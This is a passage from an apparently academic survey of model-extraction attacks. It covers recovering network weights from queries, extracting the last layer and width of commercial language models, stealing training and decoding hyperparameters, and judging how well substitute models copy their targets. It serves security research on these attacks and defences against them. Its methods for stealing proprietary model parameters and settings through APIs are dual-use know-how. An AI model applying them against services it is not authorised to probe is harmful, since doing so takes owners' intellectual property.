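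With labels alone, the attacker sees no slopes but can still find the boundary between two labels, which bends wherever it crosses a neuron's crease. The attacker takes two inputs with different labels, narrows the gap between them until it reaches the boundary, and then follows the boundary looking for bends. From enough bends caused by the same neuron, the attacker can work out its weights up to a factor. The first label-only attack needed twice as many queries for each additional neuron. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) removed this exponential growth, at least in principle, and reports recovering about a million parameters.

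However, that experiment wasn't a real attack from outside. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) explains that the experiment's software computed the direction of the boundary from the target's own weights and read the neurons' states without error. An attacker who has to estimate these things from labels would need many more queries. An updated version included a full black-box demonstration, but on a network with artificially constructed weights.

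Signs were again the hard part. The 2024 method walks along the boundary in both directions from a bend and guesses that the neuron is on in the direction in which a later layer reacts sooner. In *Normal Alignment*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that on one network with eight hidden layers, each guess was right only 52% to 57% of the time. Their method instead compares the length of the perpendicular to the boundary on the two sides of the bend. The perpendicular tends to be longer on the side where the neuron is on, because it includes that neuron's contribution. Each guess was right about 70% of the time in deep layers. Combined with a system of equations, the method recovered all 512 signs. The older method, combined with the same equations, got 469 right, and finding the others would have meant trying up to 2⁵² combinations.

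Ito and colleagues use a similar idea but compare angles instead of lengths. They also reuse the bends they have already found, so most signs need no further queries. This let them run the whole attack on trained networks using only labels.

| Work | What the target returns | Size reached | What the attacker had in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Raw outputs | 100,480 weights with one hidden layer; 1,110 with three | Nothing |
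| *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* | Raw outputs | Signs in eight hidden layers of 256 neurons | The sizes of the weights |
| *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* | Labels | About a million parameters | Access to the target's internals |
| *Navigating the Deep* | Raw outputs | Eight hidden layers of 8 neurons | Nothing |
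| Tang and colleagues | Labels | Signs in eight hidden layers of 64 neurons | Earlier layers and the sizes of the weights |
| Ito and colleagues | Labels | Six hidden layers of 16 neurons | Nothing |

All of these attackers know the architecture, can send any input they like, and face a fully connected ReLU network that computes with high precision. The rows with "Nothing" in the last column are the ones to compare with a real attack, and the deep networks in them are tiny. In *Navigating the Deep*, the complete attack on a digit classifier with fewer than 7,000 parameters took roughly 300 million queries, or more than 40,000 per parameter. At Google's 2016 minimum price, those queries would cost nearly $150,000, for a model that anyone could train on a laptop. A thief would have no reason to run this attack, but work since 2020 has made real progress in showing what a determined attacker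 can learn from outputs.

### The last layer of a language model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in 2024 that part of a large model can be easier to extract than the whole of a much smaller one. The last layer of a language model takes a list of numbers that represents the text so far and multiplies it by a matrix to get one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The length of the input list, called the model's width, is much smaller than the vocabulary.

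A model with a vocabulary of three tokens and a width of one might have a last layer that multiplies a single number by 1, 2 and −1. Depending on the prompt, its logits might be (2, 4, −2), (0.5, 1, −0.5) or (−3, −6, 3), which are all multiples of (1, 2, −1). An attacker who noticed this would know that the width is one and that the last layer's weights are in the ratio 1 : 2 : −1, without knowing anything about how the model computes the number that this layer multiplies.

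If the width is 1,024, an attacker who collects more than 1,024 lists of logits finds only 1,024 independent ones, meaning that none is a combination of the others. The same calculation gives the last layer's matrix, up to a linear transformation that the earlier layers could undo. This ambiguity is like the free factor in a ReLU neuron, but it mixes all 1,024 numbers instead of rescaling one.

Besides the last layers and widths of OpenAI's ada and babbage, this method gave them the width of gpt-3.5-turbo. They estimated that extracting that model's last layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries. The method recovered some parameters and one architectural detail, the width, but these can't generate text because everything that turns a prompt into the last layer's input (1,024 numbers in ada) was still unknown.

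### One category or two?

The best argument for a single category is that an attacker with nothing but queries can't aim higher than matching outputs, and the attackers define success that way. *Navigating the Deep* gives functional equivalence as the goal and explicitly not an exact replica. With labels only, Ito and colleagues require that

Pr[the two labels are the same] ≥ 1 − ε, with x drawn from D,

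where D is a chosen distribution of inputs. That is the formula for fidelity with a threshold. Their main result, over 98% agreement on 100,000 random inputs, is a fidelity score of the kind that people who train substitutes also report.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov combine the two goals. They describe their 2020 work as fidelity extraction, but also write that only attacks that reveal some of the actual parameters are interesting for model extraction. The methods for the two goals also overlap. Tramèr and colleagues used gradient descent to solve for a neural network's parameters. Jagielski and colleagues got their best results by adding training to direct recovery, and they describe the two approaches as the ends of a continuous spectrum.

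But an attack can recover nearly all the parameters and still not be guaranteed to copy the behaviour. In *Navigating the Deep*, the attack on the digit classifier recovered 99.68% of the weights that could affect the output. Most of the weights are in the first layer, which is easy to recover, and the attack missed almost 15% of those in the fifth layer. Only 74.82% of random inputs sent through the network avoided the missing weights, so the copy had no guarantee of being right on the other quarter. The method cannot recover some of these weights however many queries it uses. If a neuron's crease lies entirely in a region where some neuron in the previous layer is off, the weight between them has no effect at the crease, although it may matter elsewhere.

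A copy can match its target's behaviour without matching its parameters. Biswas and colleagues recovered the weights of some neurons up to a factor, froze their directions, and trained the rest of the network on the target's labels. On one small ReLU network, the copy agreed with the target on 100% of the evaluation inputs. Yet it contained the correct directions for only 29 of the 56 hidden neurons, and averaged over the layers, only about 35% of those had the right sign. The parameters were mostly wrong even though the task was very easy (the target itself was 100% accurate), they used the evaluation inputs to decide when to stop training, and they had access to the target's internals for the first stage.

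The goals also differ in difficulty for attackers who measure a chip's power consumption. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) describes attempts to recover complete trained networks this way and reports that getting a high-accuracy copy was much easier than getting the exact weights. Recovering all the exact weights under realistic conditions is still an open problem.

Some attackers also need the parameter values themselves. A logistic regression with weights 4 and −2 is a perfect copy of one with weights 2 and −1 if the attacker only wants labels. But the copy is no use for working out the training settings from the weights, because those settings influence how large the weights become.

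The attack on ada and babbage is the hardest case for a single scale of closeness. Jagielski and colleagues' definitions of accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence all require a copy that can answer queries, and this attack doesn't produce one. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did what they set out to do, and the owners took the attack seriously enough to change their interfaces, so it was more than an unfinished attempt at functional equivalence. Any classification that covers it needs a category for parameters.

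That category is narrower than the one in the 2023 survey. It covers attacks that recover part of a model, attacks whose results have been checked against the real weights, and attacks that seek the weights for a further purpose. A complete copy tested only on its outputs is a behavioural result, whatever method produced it, and belongs at the strict end of Jagielski and colleagues' scale. The neural network that Tramèr and colleagues copied in 2016 therefore moves from the parameter category to the behaviour category, unless someone compares the weights and finds that they match.

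## Are training hyperparameters a category of their own?

An attacker who has all of a model's weights can run the model, which is enough for many purposes, but still doesn't know how the owner trained it. That matters if the attacker wants to train another model equally well. Wang and Gong's attack starts with the trained weights and tries to recover the regularisation strength λ.

### Solving for λ

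Training software looks for the weights w that minimise loss + λ · R(w). At a minimum, the gradient (the list of slopes, one for each weight) is zero. Write b for the gradient of the loss and a for the gradient of R. Then

b + λa = 0.

The attacker can compute a and b from the weights, the training data and the formula for the loss, so λ is the only unknown.

Ridge regression, which fits a straight line and penalises the square of each weight, makes a good example. Suppose it has a single weight w, predicts wx, and learns from two examples, x = (1, 2) with y = (2, 3). The software minimises

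(2 − w)² + (3 − 2w)² + λw².

The slope of this expression is 10w − 16 + 2λw, and setting it to zero gives w = 8 / (5 + λ). If the owner chose λ = 1, training returns w = 4/3. The attacker turns the formula round:

λ = (8 − 5w) / w = (8 − 20/3) / (4/3) = 1.

A model with many weights gives one such equation for each weight, all with the same unknown. The equations usually disagree slightly because most software stops a little short of the exact minimum. Wang and Gong settle the disagreement by least squares, which gives

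λ̂ = −(a · b) / (a · a).

For example, if two weights give the equations 2λ = 2 and 4λ = 4.1, solving them separately gives 1 and 1.025, and the formula gives 20.4 / 20 = 1.02. Some algorithms, such as LASSO, penalise the absolute value of each weight, which has no slope at zero, so the attacker uses only the nonzero weights.

The attacker needs the training data, the learning algorithm and the parameters, though someone who lacks the parameters can steal them first. A customer of a cloud training service already knows most of this, because the customer uploaded the data, the service documents its algorithm, and some services let customers download the trained model. The service keeps its choice of λ secret, so the attacker here is the customer who owns the data and the victim is the company that trained the model.

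### Accuracy, rounding and a cheaper bill at Amazon

Wang and Gong tested the attack on six public datasets with between 100 and 45,210 examples. They recovered λ from the regressions with relative errors below 0.0001, and also from logistic regressions, support vector machines and small neural networks. Ridge regression gave the most accurate results because its exact minimum can be calculated with a formula. They also prove that the attack returns λ exactly if the weights are at an exact minimum, and that small deviations from it cause a proportional error in the estimate λ̂. The attack still worked well when they used weights stolen by the equation-solving method of Tramèr and colleagues instead of the true ones.

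The proof suggests defending λ by rounding the weights before giving them to the customer. In the example, rounding 4/3 to 1.3 changes the estimate of λ to (8 − 6.5) / 1.3, or about 1.15, so an error of 2.5% in the weight becomes an error of 15% in λ. In Wang and Gong's experiments, rounding to one decimal place worsened the models' test performance by less than 2%.

How much protection rounding gives depends on the algorithm. On one dataset, rounding to one decimal multiplied the error for ridge regression by about 10¹¹, though from almost zero, and the error for LASSO by only 100. LASSO's errors stayed below about 0.001 on all the datasets. With squared penalties, the vector a is proportional to the weights, which are often small, and dividing by small numbers magnifies the rounding error. With absolute-value penalties, a consists of ones and minus ones, so the division doesn't magnify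 the error in this way.

They also used the attack to save money on training. They let the service search for λ on a small sample of the data, stole the value it found, and then paid for one ordinary training run on all the data. They did this with a logistic regression on Amazon's platform, using SigOpt, a separate tuning service, to choose λ. Amazon didn't reveal the weights, so they stole those with 200 queries before stealing λ.

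| Method | Cost | Shortfall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search for λ and train on all the data | $1.02 | – |
| Search for λ and train on 15% of the data | $0.15 | 5.1% |
| Search on 3% of the data, steal λ, train on all the data | $0.16 | 0.92% |

The shortfall is relative to the accuracy of the $1.02 model. The sums are small, but the saving grows with the dataset because the cost of the search rises faster than the amount of data. In a simulation with a support vector machine, the method needed a fifteenth of the computation and lost almost no accuracy.

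### Guessing settings from a network's answers

The equations can't recover settings such as the batch size, which doesn't appear in the expression that the software minimises and affects only how the software reaches the minimum. Oh et al. (2017), in *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, treated the problem as classification instead. They trained a meta-model to guess from a network's answers how its owner had built it.

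For this they needed networks with known settings, so they trained 10,000 classifiers of handwritten digits, varying the structure, the training procedure and the training data at random. The training took 40 days of computing on a graphics processor. They discarded classifiers with less than 98% accuracy and added ensembles, which combine several networks, to give 11,282 models in total. They trained the meta-model on 5,000 of these and tested it on 1,000 others. In the best version, they also optimised the 100 images sent to each network so that the answers would reveal as much as possible.

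The table gives the meta-model's accuracy on each of the 12 attributes. The last column shows how much of the gap between chance and 100% accuracy the meta-model closed, calculated as (score − chance) / (100 − chance).

| Attribute | Kind | Chance | Meta-model | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max pooling (a step that shrinks the image) | Architecture | 50.0% | 99.5% | 99% |
| Filter size | Architecture | 50.0% | 97.7% | 95% |
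| Which part of the data the owner used | Data | 14.3% | 95.6% | 95% |
| Dropout | Architecture | 50.0% | 95.8% | 92% |
| Type of unit | Architecture | 25.0% | 88.4% | 85% |
| Amount of data | Data | 33.3% | 84.8% | 77% |
| Number of convolutional layers | Architecture | 33.3% | 80.3% | 70% |
| Number of fully connected layers | Architecture | 33.3% | 80.2% | 70% |
| Optimiser | Training | 33.3% | 79.3% | 69% |
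| Number of parameters | Architecture | 12.5% | 45.2% | 37% |
| Batch size | Training | 33.3% | 54.3% | 31% |
| Single network or ensemble | Architecture | 50.0% | 60.2% | 20% |
| Average | | 34.9% | 80.1% | |

The scores behind the 80.1% average vary widely. The meta-model almost always identifies whether a network uses max pooling, but it gets the batch size right only slightly more than half the time. The raw scores can also mislead because some attributes are easier to guess by chance. The score for ensembles (60.2%) is higher than the one for the number of parameters (45.2%), but random guessing would score 50% on the first and only 12.5% on the second.

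The results depend heavily on what the target returns. With 100 ordinary images and full probabilities, the meta-model averaged 73.4% accuracy. With only the most likely digit, it averaged 39.5%, barely above chance, because good classifiers nearly always agree on that digit. The least likely digit was much more informative (54.4%), but few real services would return it. Optimised images help an attacker who sees only labels. One image, which makes networks with max pooling output "1" and the others "0", identified max pooling 94.8% of the time. But it doesn't look like a digit, so an owner who watches for odd queries could spot it.

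A meta-model can only choose among the options it saw in training. If the target has five convolutional layers and the training networks have at most four, the attacker will get a wrong answer. Such a gap has less effect on guesses about other attributes. When Oh and colleagues trained the meta-model on networks with two or three layers of each type and tested it on networks with four, it kept 80.7% of its advantage over chance on the remaining attributes.

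The attacker also needs data like the owner's to train the collection, a requirement that later work tries to remove. *DREAM* (2023) trains the meta-model on networks built from several kinds of data, so that it learns signs of each setting that don't depend on the data. *DREAM* (2024) develops the same idea, treating each source of data as a separate domain and the target as one the meta-model hasn't seen.

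### Where architecture belongs

Oh and colleagues call all 12 of their attributes "model attributes". *Privacy in Deep Learning*, a 2020 survey, likewise counts both the regularisation coefficient and the architecture as hyperparameters. The 2023 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues separates training hyperparameters from architecture and therefore lists the meta-model attack under both.

The best reason for giving training hyperparameters a category of their own is that someone who has the complete model file would still have to infer them. That person knows the architecture, because the model can't run without it, but not λ, the batch size or the optimiser. Oliynyk and colleagues similarly observe that someone with full access to a model has no reason to steal it but could still try to steal its training hyperparameters. This is true of no other asset in their scheme.

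The test doesn't always match the usual labels. Oh and colleagues count dropout as architecture, but it switches off random neurons during training and normally does nothing afterwards, so by this test it is a training setting. Their two data attributes also count as training settings, since a model file doesn't record which quarter of the examples the owner used. The 2023 survey has no row for these attributes, even though the meta-model recovered them better than it recovered the batch size or the optimiser.

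Side-channel attacks also separate architecture from training hyperparameters. To answer a query, a machine has to carry out the computation the architecture prescribes, and each layer affects how long this takes, which parts of memory it uses and how much power it draws. An attacker who shares the machine can, for example, remove a piece of shared memory from the cache (a small, fast memory), wait, and then time how long it takes to read that piece again. A fast read means the target used it in the meantime. Repeating this many times reveals which operations the network performs and in what order.

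Many such attacks narrow down the possibilities without identifying the architecture outright. Hong and colleagues compared their observations with 13 candidate networks and picked out the right one. Duddu and colleagues used timing to find a network's depth, then searched architectures of that depth for the one whose predictions were most like the target's, using similar behaviour as evidence about structure. The optimiser and batch size play no part in answering a query, so a machine that only answers queries cannot directly leak them through its power use or timing.

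### Settings and sizes of language models

Language model owners also choose settings after training, including those of the decoding algorithm, which uses the model's token probabilities to pick the next token. The algorithm may sharpen or flatten the probabilities using a setting called temperature, keep only the k most likely tokens (top-k sampling), or keep the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p (nucleus sampling). *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (Naseh, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can work out both the method and its settings.

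For example, suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the service uses a temperature of 0.5. This squares the probabilities and rescales them to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. An attacker who samples the same prompt many times will see the first token about 2.78 times as often as the second. If the attacker also knows that the ratio of the original probabilities is 1.67, they can calculate the temperature as ln(1.67) / ln(2.78) = 0.5. If the third token never appeared, that would point to top-k sampling with k = 2.

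Naseh and colleagues identified the decoding methods almost perfectly. The attack cost $0.80, $1, $4 and $40 on four versions of GPT-3. They chose the decoding settings themselves and did not attack a product in use. To show why a company might care, they estimated that paying people to compare nine decoding configurations would cost $63,000. They judged success by how close the recovered settings were to the real ones and by whether the resulting probabilities matched the target's. Their stated final goal was to match the probabilities.

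These settings don't fit any of the three exact properties in the 2023 survey. They aren't learned, they play no part in training, and they don't change the network's structure. Like the architecture, though, they are needed for the service to produce its answers.

Recent attacks that estimate the size of language models are much less precise. The method that Carlini and colleagues used in 2024 to find a model's width needed a setting for raising or lowering the odds of chosen tokens, which the main providers have since removed or restricted. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses only the log probability of each token that the model outputs. Its prompts are made of unusual symbols, such as Braille, emoji and mixed alphabets, so that many different tokens could plausibly come next. The method samples each prompt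 repeatedly and keeps the tokens that appeared under all the prompts. As in the earlier attack, the number of independent lists of scores gives the width, provided that there are more shared tokens than the width.

The attack then estimates the number of layers and parameters from the width and from the time the service takes to return its first token. On 32 openly available models, the width estimates were off by 23% on average. Four were exactly right, and 12 were within 10%. For models with over 3 billion parameters, the estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53%. The attack needs more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters, which would cost more than $200,000 at $1 per million tokens.

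Other methods use only text. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asks a model 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure. Such facts can't be worked out by reasoning, so the model has to store them, and storing more facts takes more parameters. Li fits the relation between score and size on 93 open models and applies it to closed ones. The 90% interval is about a factor of three in each direction, so an estimate of 600 billion parameters has a range of roughly 200 billion to 1.8 trillion. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, measures how well a model continues famous texts, such as classic novels and scripture, and derives a lower bound on its size.

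The 2023 survey's heading "stealing exact model properties" describes these methods badly. They recover a property of the target only approximately, and an estimate within a factor of three is far from the near-exact match that the survey requires. They still harm an owner who keeps a model's size secret.

### Three ways to score a stolen setting

Wang and Gong measure the relative error in λ, Oh and colleagues count correct guesses, and the Amazon experiment compares the accuracy of models trained with and without the stolen value. These measures can rank the same attacks differently.

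In the ridge example, an attacker who estimates λ as 1.15 when it is really 1 has a relative error of 15%. Retraining with that value gives a weight of 1.3 instead of 1.333. If the true λ is 0.001 and the attacker estimates 0.002, the relative error is 100%, but the weight changes only from 1.5997 to 1.5994. The retrained model is therefore much closer to the original than in the first case.

Counting correct guesses has a different weakness, because all wrong answers count the same. Mistaking a batch size of 64 for 128 is scored the same as mistaking it for 256. Oh and colleagues found that the meta-model's errors fell mostly on neighbouring values, so for numerical settings its guesses were closer to the true values than its score suggests. Relative error would capture this, but it can't be calculated for an optimiser or a type of unit.

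Retraining measures how useful the stolen setting is to the attacker, but the result also reflects everything else that affects accuracy. Wang and Gong attribute their good results partly to learning algorithms' tolerance of small changes in λ. High accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of a good estimate when the algorithm is more tolerant. To isolate how much the theft helped, one would also have to train on all the data with a λ that came from neither a search nor an attack, such as the software's default. None of the three methods in the Amazon experiment does this, and the $0.15 model differs from the others in the amount of training data as well as in λ.

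Oh and colleagues add a fourth measure, how much the stolen information helps a further attack. With 100 queries, they correctly identified which of five families an image classifier belonged to 90.4% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. They then altered images to fool networks from the predicted family, and the target misclassified 85.7% of them, compared with 82.2% when the images were designed to fool all the families. When they were told the correct family, the figure was 86.2%. Stealing the family information therefore raised the misclassification rate by only 3.5 percentage points, even though the predictions were usually correct.

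Judging an attack by the retrained model's accuracy doesn't turn it into behaviour stealing, even though the formula is the same as the one for copies that aim to match the target's level of effectiveness. The Amazon experiment didn't copy any model's behaviour. The final model learned from the customer's own labelled data, and the expensive model it was compared with played no part in its training. Wang and Gong did steal the small model's weights, but only to find λ.

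An attacker can also recover every training setting and still not reproduce the target. Two neural networks trained with the same settings but different random starting weights make different mistakes. Ridge regression is an exception because it has a single minimum, so anyone with the same data and λ gets the same model. But in Wang and Gong's attack, the attacker already has that model. The stolen λ is useful only for training on other data, where there may be no target model to match. The accuracy of the retrained model therefore measures how useful the setting is, and the attack still counts as stealing a training hyperparameter.

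### Settings that leave the same model

The equations have a unique solution for λ only if the attacker knows the algorithm. Wang and Gong point out that a logistic regression with one λ and a support vector machine with another might learn the same weights from the same data. An attacker couldn't then tell from the model which one the owner had used. They conclude that stealing the algorithm and its hyperparameter together may be impossible in some cases, and their attack doesn't attempt it.

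Even with a known algorithm, different hyperparameter values can give the same model. If LASSO replaces ridge regression in the example, the software minimises (2 − w)² + (3 − 2w)² + λ|w|, and the weight is (16 − λ) / 10 when λ is below 16. From 16 upwards, the penalty outweighs any improvement in fit, and w is zero. An owner who chose 20 and one who chose 200 would have identical models, so no attack on the model could tell them apart. Wang and Gong reply that an owner who wants a useful model has to stay below the threshold. That is a fair answer for one weight, but it doesn't address values below the threshold that give almost the same model.

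Two settings that produce the same model can still give different results when someone uses them again. Suppose the attacker trains on ten copies of the same two examples. The loss is a sum over the examples, so it grows tenfold, while the penalty stays the same. The weight is now (160 − λ) / 100 for λ below 160. With λ = 20 it is 1.4, and with λ = 200 it is still zero, although both settings gave the same model on the original data.

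Near-ties are more common than exact ones. With λ at 0.001, the ridge weight is 1.5997, which rounds to 1.6. The attacker's formula then gives λ = 0, as if the owner had used no regularisation. Batch size is probably hard to recover for a similar reason, since networks trained with batches of 64 and 128 can give very similar answers. In such cases, a single best guess overstates what the attacker has learned. A range for λ, or a probability for each batch size, would be more accurate. A meta-model can supply these probabilities because it scores every option before choosing one.

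## What high accuracy or fidelity does and does not show

A stolen hyperparameter can be compared with the owner's value, but an attack that steals behaviour produces a whole model, which is usually judged by its accuracy or fidelity. A model built without using the target can also score well on both, so the scores mean little without some idea of what the attacker could have achieved alone.

### Substitute training step by step

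The attacker first needs inputs to send to the target model. Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish four kinds in their 2025 review. Suppose the target sorts small photographs into ten classes of animals and vehicles, as models trained on the public CIFAR-10 collection do. Original data would be photographs from that collection, and problem-domain data would be other photographs of the same classes. Non-problem-domain data might be photographs of house numbers. The fourth kind is generated images, which an attacker uses when they have no real data.

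Real photographs usually give a more accurate copy with fewer queries than generated images do, but not always. *DivQAT* (Khaled, Gohring de Magalhães and Nicolescu, 2025) compared attacks that sent 50,000 photographs from other public collections with attacks that sent 20 million generated images. On a CIFAR-10 model with a 16.37% error rate, the photographs gave a copy with 20.56% errors, while two methods of generating images gave copies with 42.82% and 67.70%. On a model that reads house numbers (5.82% errors), the photographs, which showed animals and vehicles, gave a copy with 9.22% errors, while the generated images gave copies with 6.89% and 7.18%.

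The next step is **labelling**, in which the attacker records the target's output for each input. This produces an ordinary training set, except that the labels come from a model.

In the **training** step, the attacker adjusts the substitute to bring its outputs closer to the recorded ones, usually by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For one input this is

loss = −Σ pₖ · ln(qₖ),

where pₖ is the target's probability for class k and qₖ is the substitute's. If the target gave three classes 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the substitute gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss is 0.887. It falls to its minimum of 0.802 when the substitute gives exactly the target's probabilities. If the attacker has only a label, p is 1 for that class and 0 for the others.

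Jagielski and colleagues flatten the target's probabilities slightly before training by raising each to the power 1/1.5 and rescaling. This turns 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01 into about 0.79, 0.17 and 0.04, so the less likely classes count for more.

The attacker also has to choose an architecture for the substitute. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) trained 180 substitutes for each of three CIFAR-10 targets. With 1,000 queries, the smaller ResNet-18 made better copies than ResNet-34, even when the target was a ResNet-34. With 45,000 queries, ResNet-34 did best. They conclude that the substitute's architecture should suit the attacker's data, regardless of the target's architecture.

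Since the attacker pays for each answer, much research aims to reduce the number of queries. Active learning picks the inputs whose labels would most improve the substitute. A related method alters inputs until the substitute changes its answer, then queries the target for their labels, which corrects the substitute where it is least reliable. Semi-supervised learning also uses inputs that the attacker never sent to the target. For example, Jagielski and colleagues rotated unlabelled photographs by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained the substitute to identify the rotation, which needs no labels from anyone.

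MixMatch trains the substitute model partly on labels that the substitute guesses itself. With 250 queries to a model that recognises house numbers with 97.36% accuracy, ordinary training gave a copy with 79.25% accuracy, and MixMatch gave one with 95.82%. Both copies used the same number of queries, so the extra 16.57 points came from the attacker's own unlabelled photographs. Ordinary training reached only 94.25% with 4,000 queries.

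### How much agreement accuracy guarantees

The accuracies of two models already fix a range for the fidelity between them. Suppose the target gives the true answer on a share a of the test inputs, and the copy on a share b. The target is wrong on 1 − a of them and the copy on 1 − b, so at least one of the two is wrong on at most (1 − a) + (1 − b). On all the other inputs both are right, and therefore agree:

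fidelity ≥ 1 − (1 − a) − (1 − b) = a + b − 1.

The upper limit holds because two models' accuracies can differ only where their labels do, so the models must disagree on at least |a − b| of the inputs:

fidelity ≤ 1 − |a − b|.

Copy C of the spam filter is at the lower limit (0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6), and Copy B is at the upper limit.

Two models with 95% accuracy agree on at least 90% of the inputs, even if they were developed separately. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, of the inputs, just above the minimum. Real models tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so they would probably agree more often than that.

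The table applies the two limits to copies made by Jagielski and colleagues with MixMatch and by Oliynyk and colleagues with 45,000 queries.

| Target and attack | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Lowest possible fidelity | Measured fidelity | Highest possible fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, MixMatch, 4,000 queries | 97.36% | 97.07% | 94.43% | 97.61% | 99.71% |
| CIFAR-10, MixMatch, 250 queries | 95.75% | 87.98% | 83.73% | 88.79% | 92.23% |
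| CIFAR-10, SimpleNet (a small network) | 91.76% | 90.27% | 82.03% | 90.61% | 98.51% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 trained from scratch | 93.61% | 96.67% | 90.28% | 93.50% | 96.94% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 pre-trained on other images | 97.14% | 96.49% | 93.63% | 96.84% | 99.35% |

Any model as accurate as the copy would agree with the target on at least 94.43% of the test images, however its developer had trained it. A fidelity of 97.61% is therefore weaker evidence of a near-perfect theft than it seems. The two models' accuracies limit the possible fidelity only if all three scores come from the same test inputs, so a fidelity outside those limits means that something went wrong in the measurement.

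### What the attacker could have achieved alone

The lower limit is a worst case, and a real model trained without the target is a better comparison. Jagielski and colleagues made this comparison for a large image classifier with 193 million parameters, which its developers had trained on a billion Instagram photographs. The attacker had 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a public collection with 1,000 classes. The researchers trained one model on ImageNet's own labels, without using the target, and another with the same architecture on the target's probabilities for the same photographs.

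They scored both with top-5 measures, which accept an answer if it is among the model's five most probable classes.

| Photographs used | Top-5 accuracy: public labels / target's answers | Top-5 fidelity: public labels / target's answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 1.3 million | 93.70% / 94.26% | 95.11% / 96.24% |
| A tenth | 83.50% / 84.81% | 84.96% / 86.36% |
| A tenth, plus rotation training | 85.10% / 86.17% | 86.29% / 88.16% |

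Reported alone, a fidelity of 96.24% would overstate how much the attacker gained from the target. The model trained without the target already reached 95.11%, so about 1.3 million queries added 1.13 points, or 23% of the gap between that baseline and perfect fidelity.

The baseline also helps separate the target's contribution from that of better training. On the stricter test, which counts only the model's first choice, a network trained on public labels had 61.2% accuracy. Rotation training raised this to 62.5%, and adding the target's answers raised it to 64.5%. So 1.3 of the 3.3 points gained came from rotation training, not the target. Jagielski and colleagues avoid overclaiming by counting this attack as successful only if the copy beats the baseline.

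In *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023), Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues found that the target gave an attacker almost nothing beyond labels for its data. They gave the attacker a random part of the target's own training data and trained copies using the true labels, the target's probabilities, or only the target's top label. On CIFAR-10 and on MNLI, a language task, the three copies were about equally accurate and learned equally fast.

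The disagreement probably comes from the choice of targets. Shafran and colleagues' target was trained on the same labelled dataset that the attacker drew on, so its labels could hardly be better than the true ones. The Instagram model was trained on a billion photographs that the attacker didn't have, and its answers reflect some of that data. Whether querying a target works better than training without it therefore depends on how much the target's training data adds to the attacker's.

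Attacking a labelling service can still be worthwhile if labels are expensive. Shafran and colleagues estimate that a commercial service would label all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images for $2,000 to $2,400. An attack that sends 20 million generated images would save money only if each query cost less than $0.00012. At the $0.50 per thousand that Google charged in 2016, the queries alone would cost $10,000. An attacker with 3,000 suitable photographs could break even at up to $0.80 per query. Medical images are the likely exception to these low labelling prices, since they need expert labels.

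Shafran and colleagues also tested how much the attacker's own data contributes. An attacker with 1% of the target's training data could improve the copy's accuracy by up to 50% by adding queries with unrelated images, but one with half the data gained at most 1.4%. They also made the target return false but consistent answers to unusual inputs. The copies' accuracy then fell towards, and sometimes below, what the attacker could get from its own data, and the drop was largest when the attacker had little data. They left out fidelity, so we can conclude little from their results about attackers who want to copy the target's mistakes in order to prepare another attack.

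Evaluating a defence also requires a baseline. Khaled and colleagues' defence changes how the owner compresses a model for use on small devices, so that its probabilities mislead a copier. On CIFAR-10 it raised the copy's error rate from 20.40% to 23.52%, but it also raised the target's from 15.52% to 20.03%. Part of the copy's decline therefore reflects the target's own, and the copy ended up closer to the target's accuracy than before. Khaled and colleagues also report how often the two models disagree, and disagreement rose in most cases.

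### Right answers are easier to copy than mistakes

In the table of limits, one copy is more accurate than its target, a ResNet-34 trained from scratch (96.67% against 93.61%). Oliynyk and colleagues report enough detail to work out what happened on each of the 10,000 test images.

| | Target right (9,361 images) | Target wrong (639 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy gives the target's answer | 9,215 | 135 |
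| Copy gives the true answer instead | – | 452 |
| Copy gives a different wrong answer | 146 | 52 |

The copy repeated 98.44% of the target's correct answers but only 21.13% of its mistakes. It corrected most of the other mistakes, probably because it started from weights trained on ImageNet, while the target was trained from scratch. For the other two targets in the experiment, the copies repeated 43.57% and 51.40% of the mistakes.

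Tramèr and colleagues had seen this possibility in 2016. They define the **test error** as

R_test = (number of test inputs on which f and f̂ disagree) / (number of test inputs),

which is one minus the fidelity. The true labels play no part in it. In a footnote they remark that a copy can predict the true labels better than the target does and still have a large test error. The ResNet copy is a mild case, with a test error of 6.5%. For an extreme one, imagine a target that is right half the time and a copy that is always right. By the upper limit, they agree on at most half the inputs.

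This also explains why better targets give copies with higher fidelity. In Oliynyk and colleagues' experiments, targets with accuracies of 91.76%, 93.61% and 97.14% gave copies with fidelities of 90.61%, 93.50% and 96.84% when the architectures matched. A higher fidelity score may therefore mean only that the researcher attacked a better model. The link between accuracy and fidelity is only a tendency, although Oliynyk and colleagues say that the target's accuracy limits the fidelity. Another of their copies reached 91.95% fidelity to the target with 91.76% accuracy, and Copy B of the spam filter has perfect fidelity to a target that is wrong a fifth of the time.

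### Two runs of the same training

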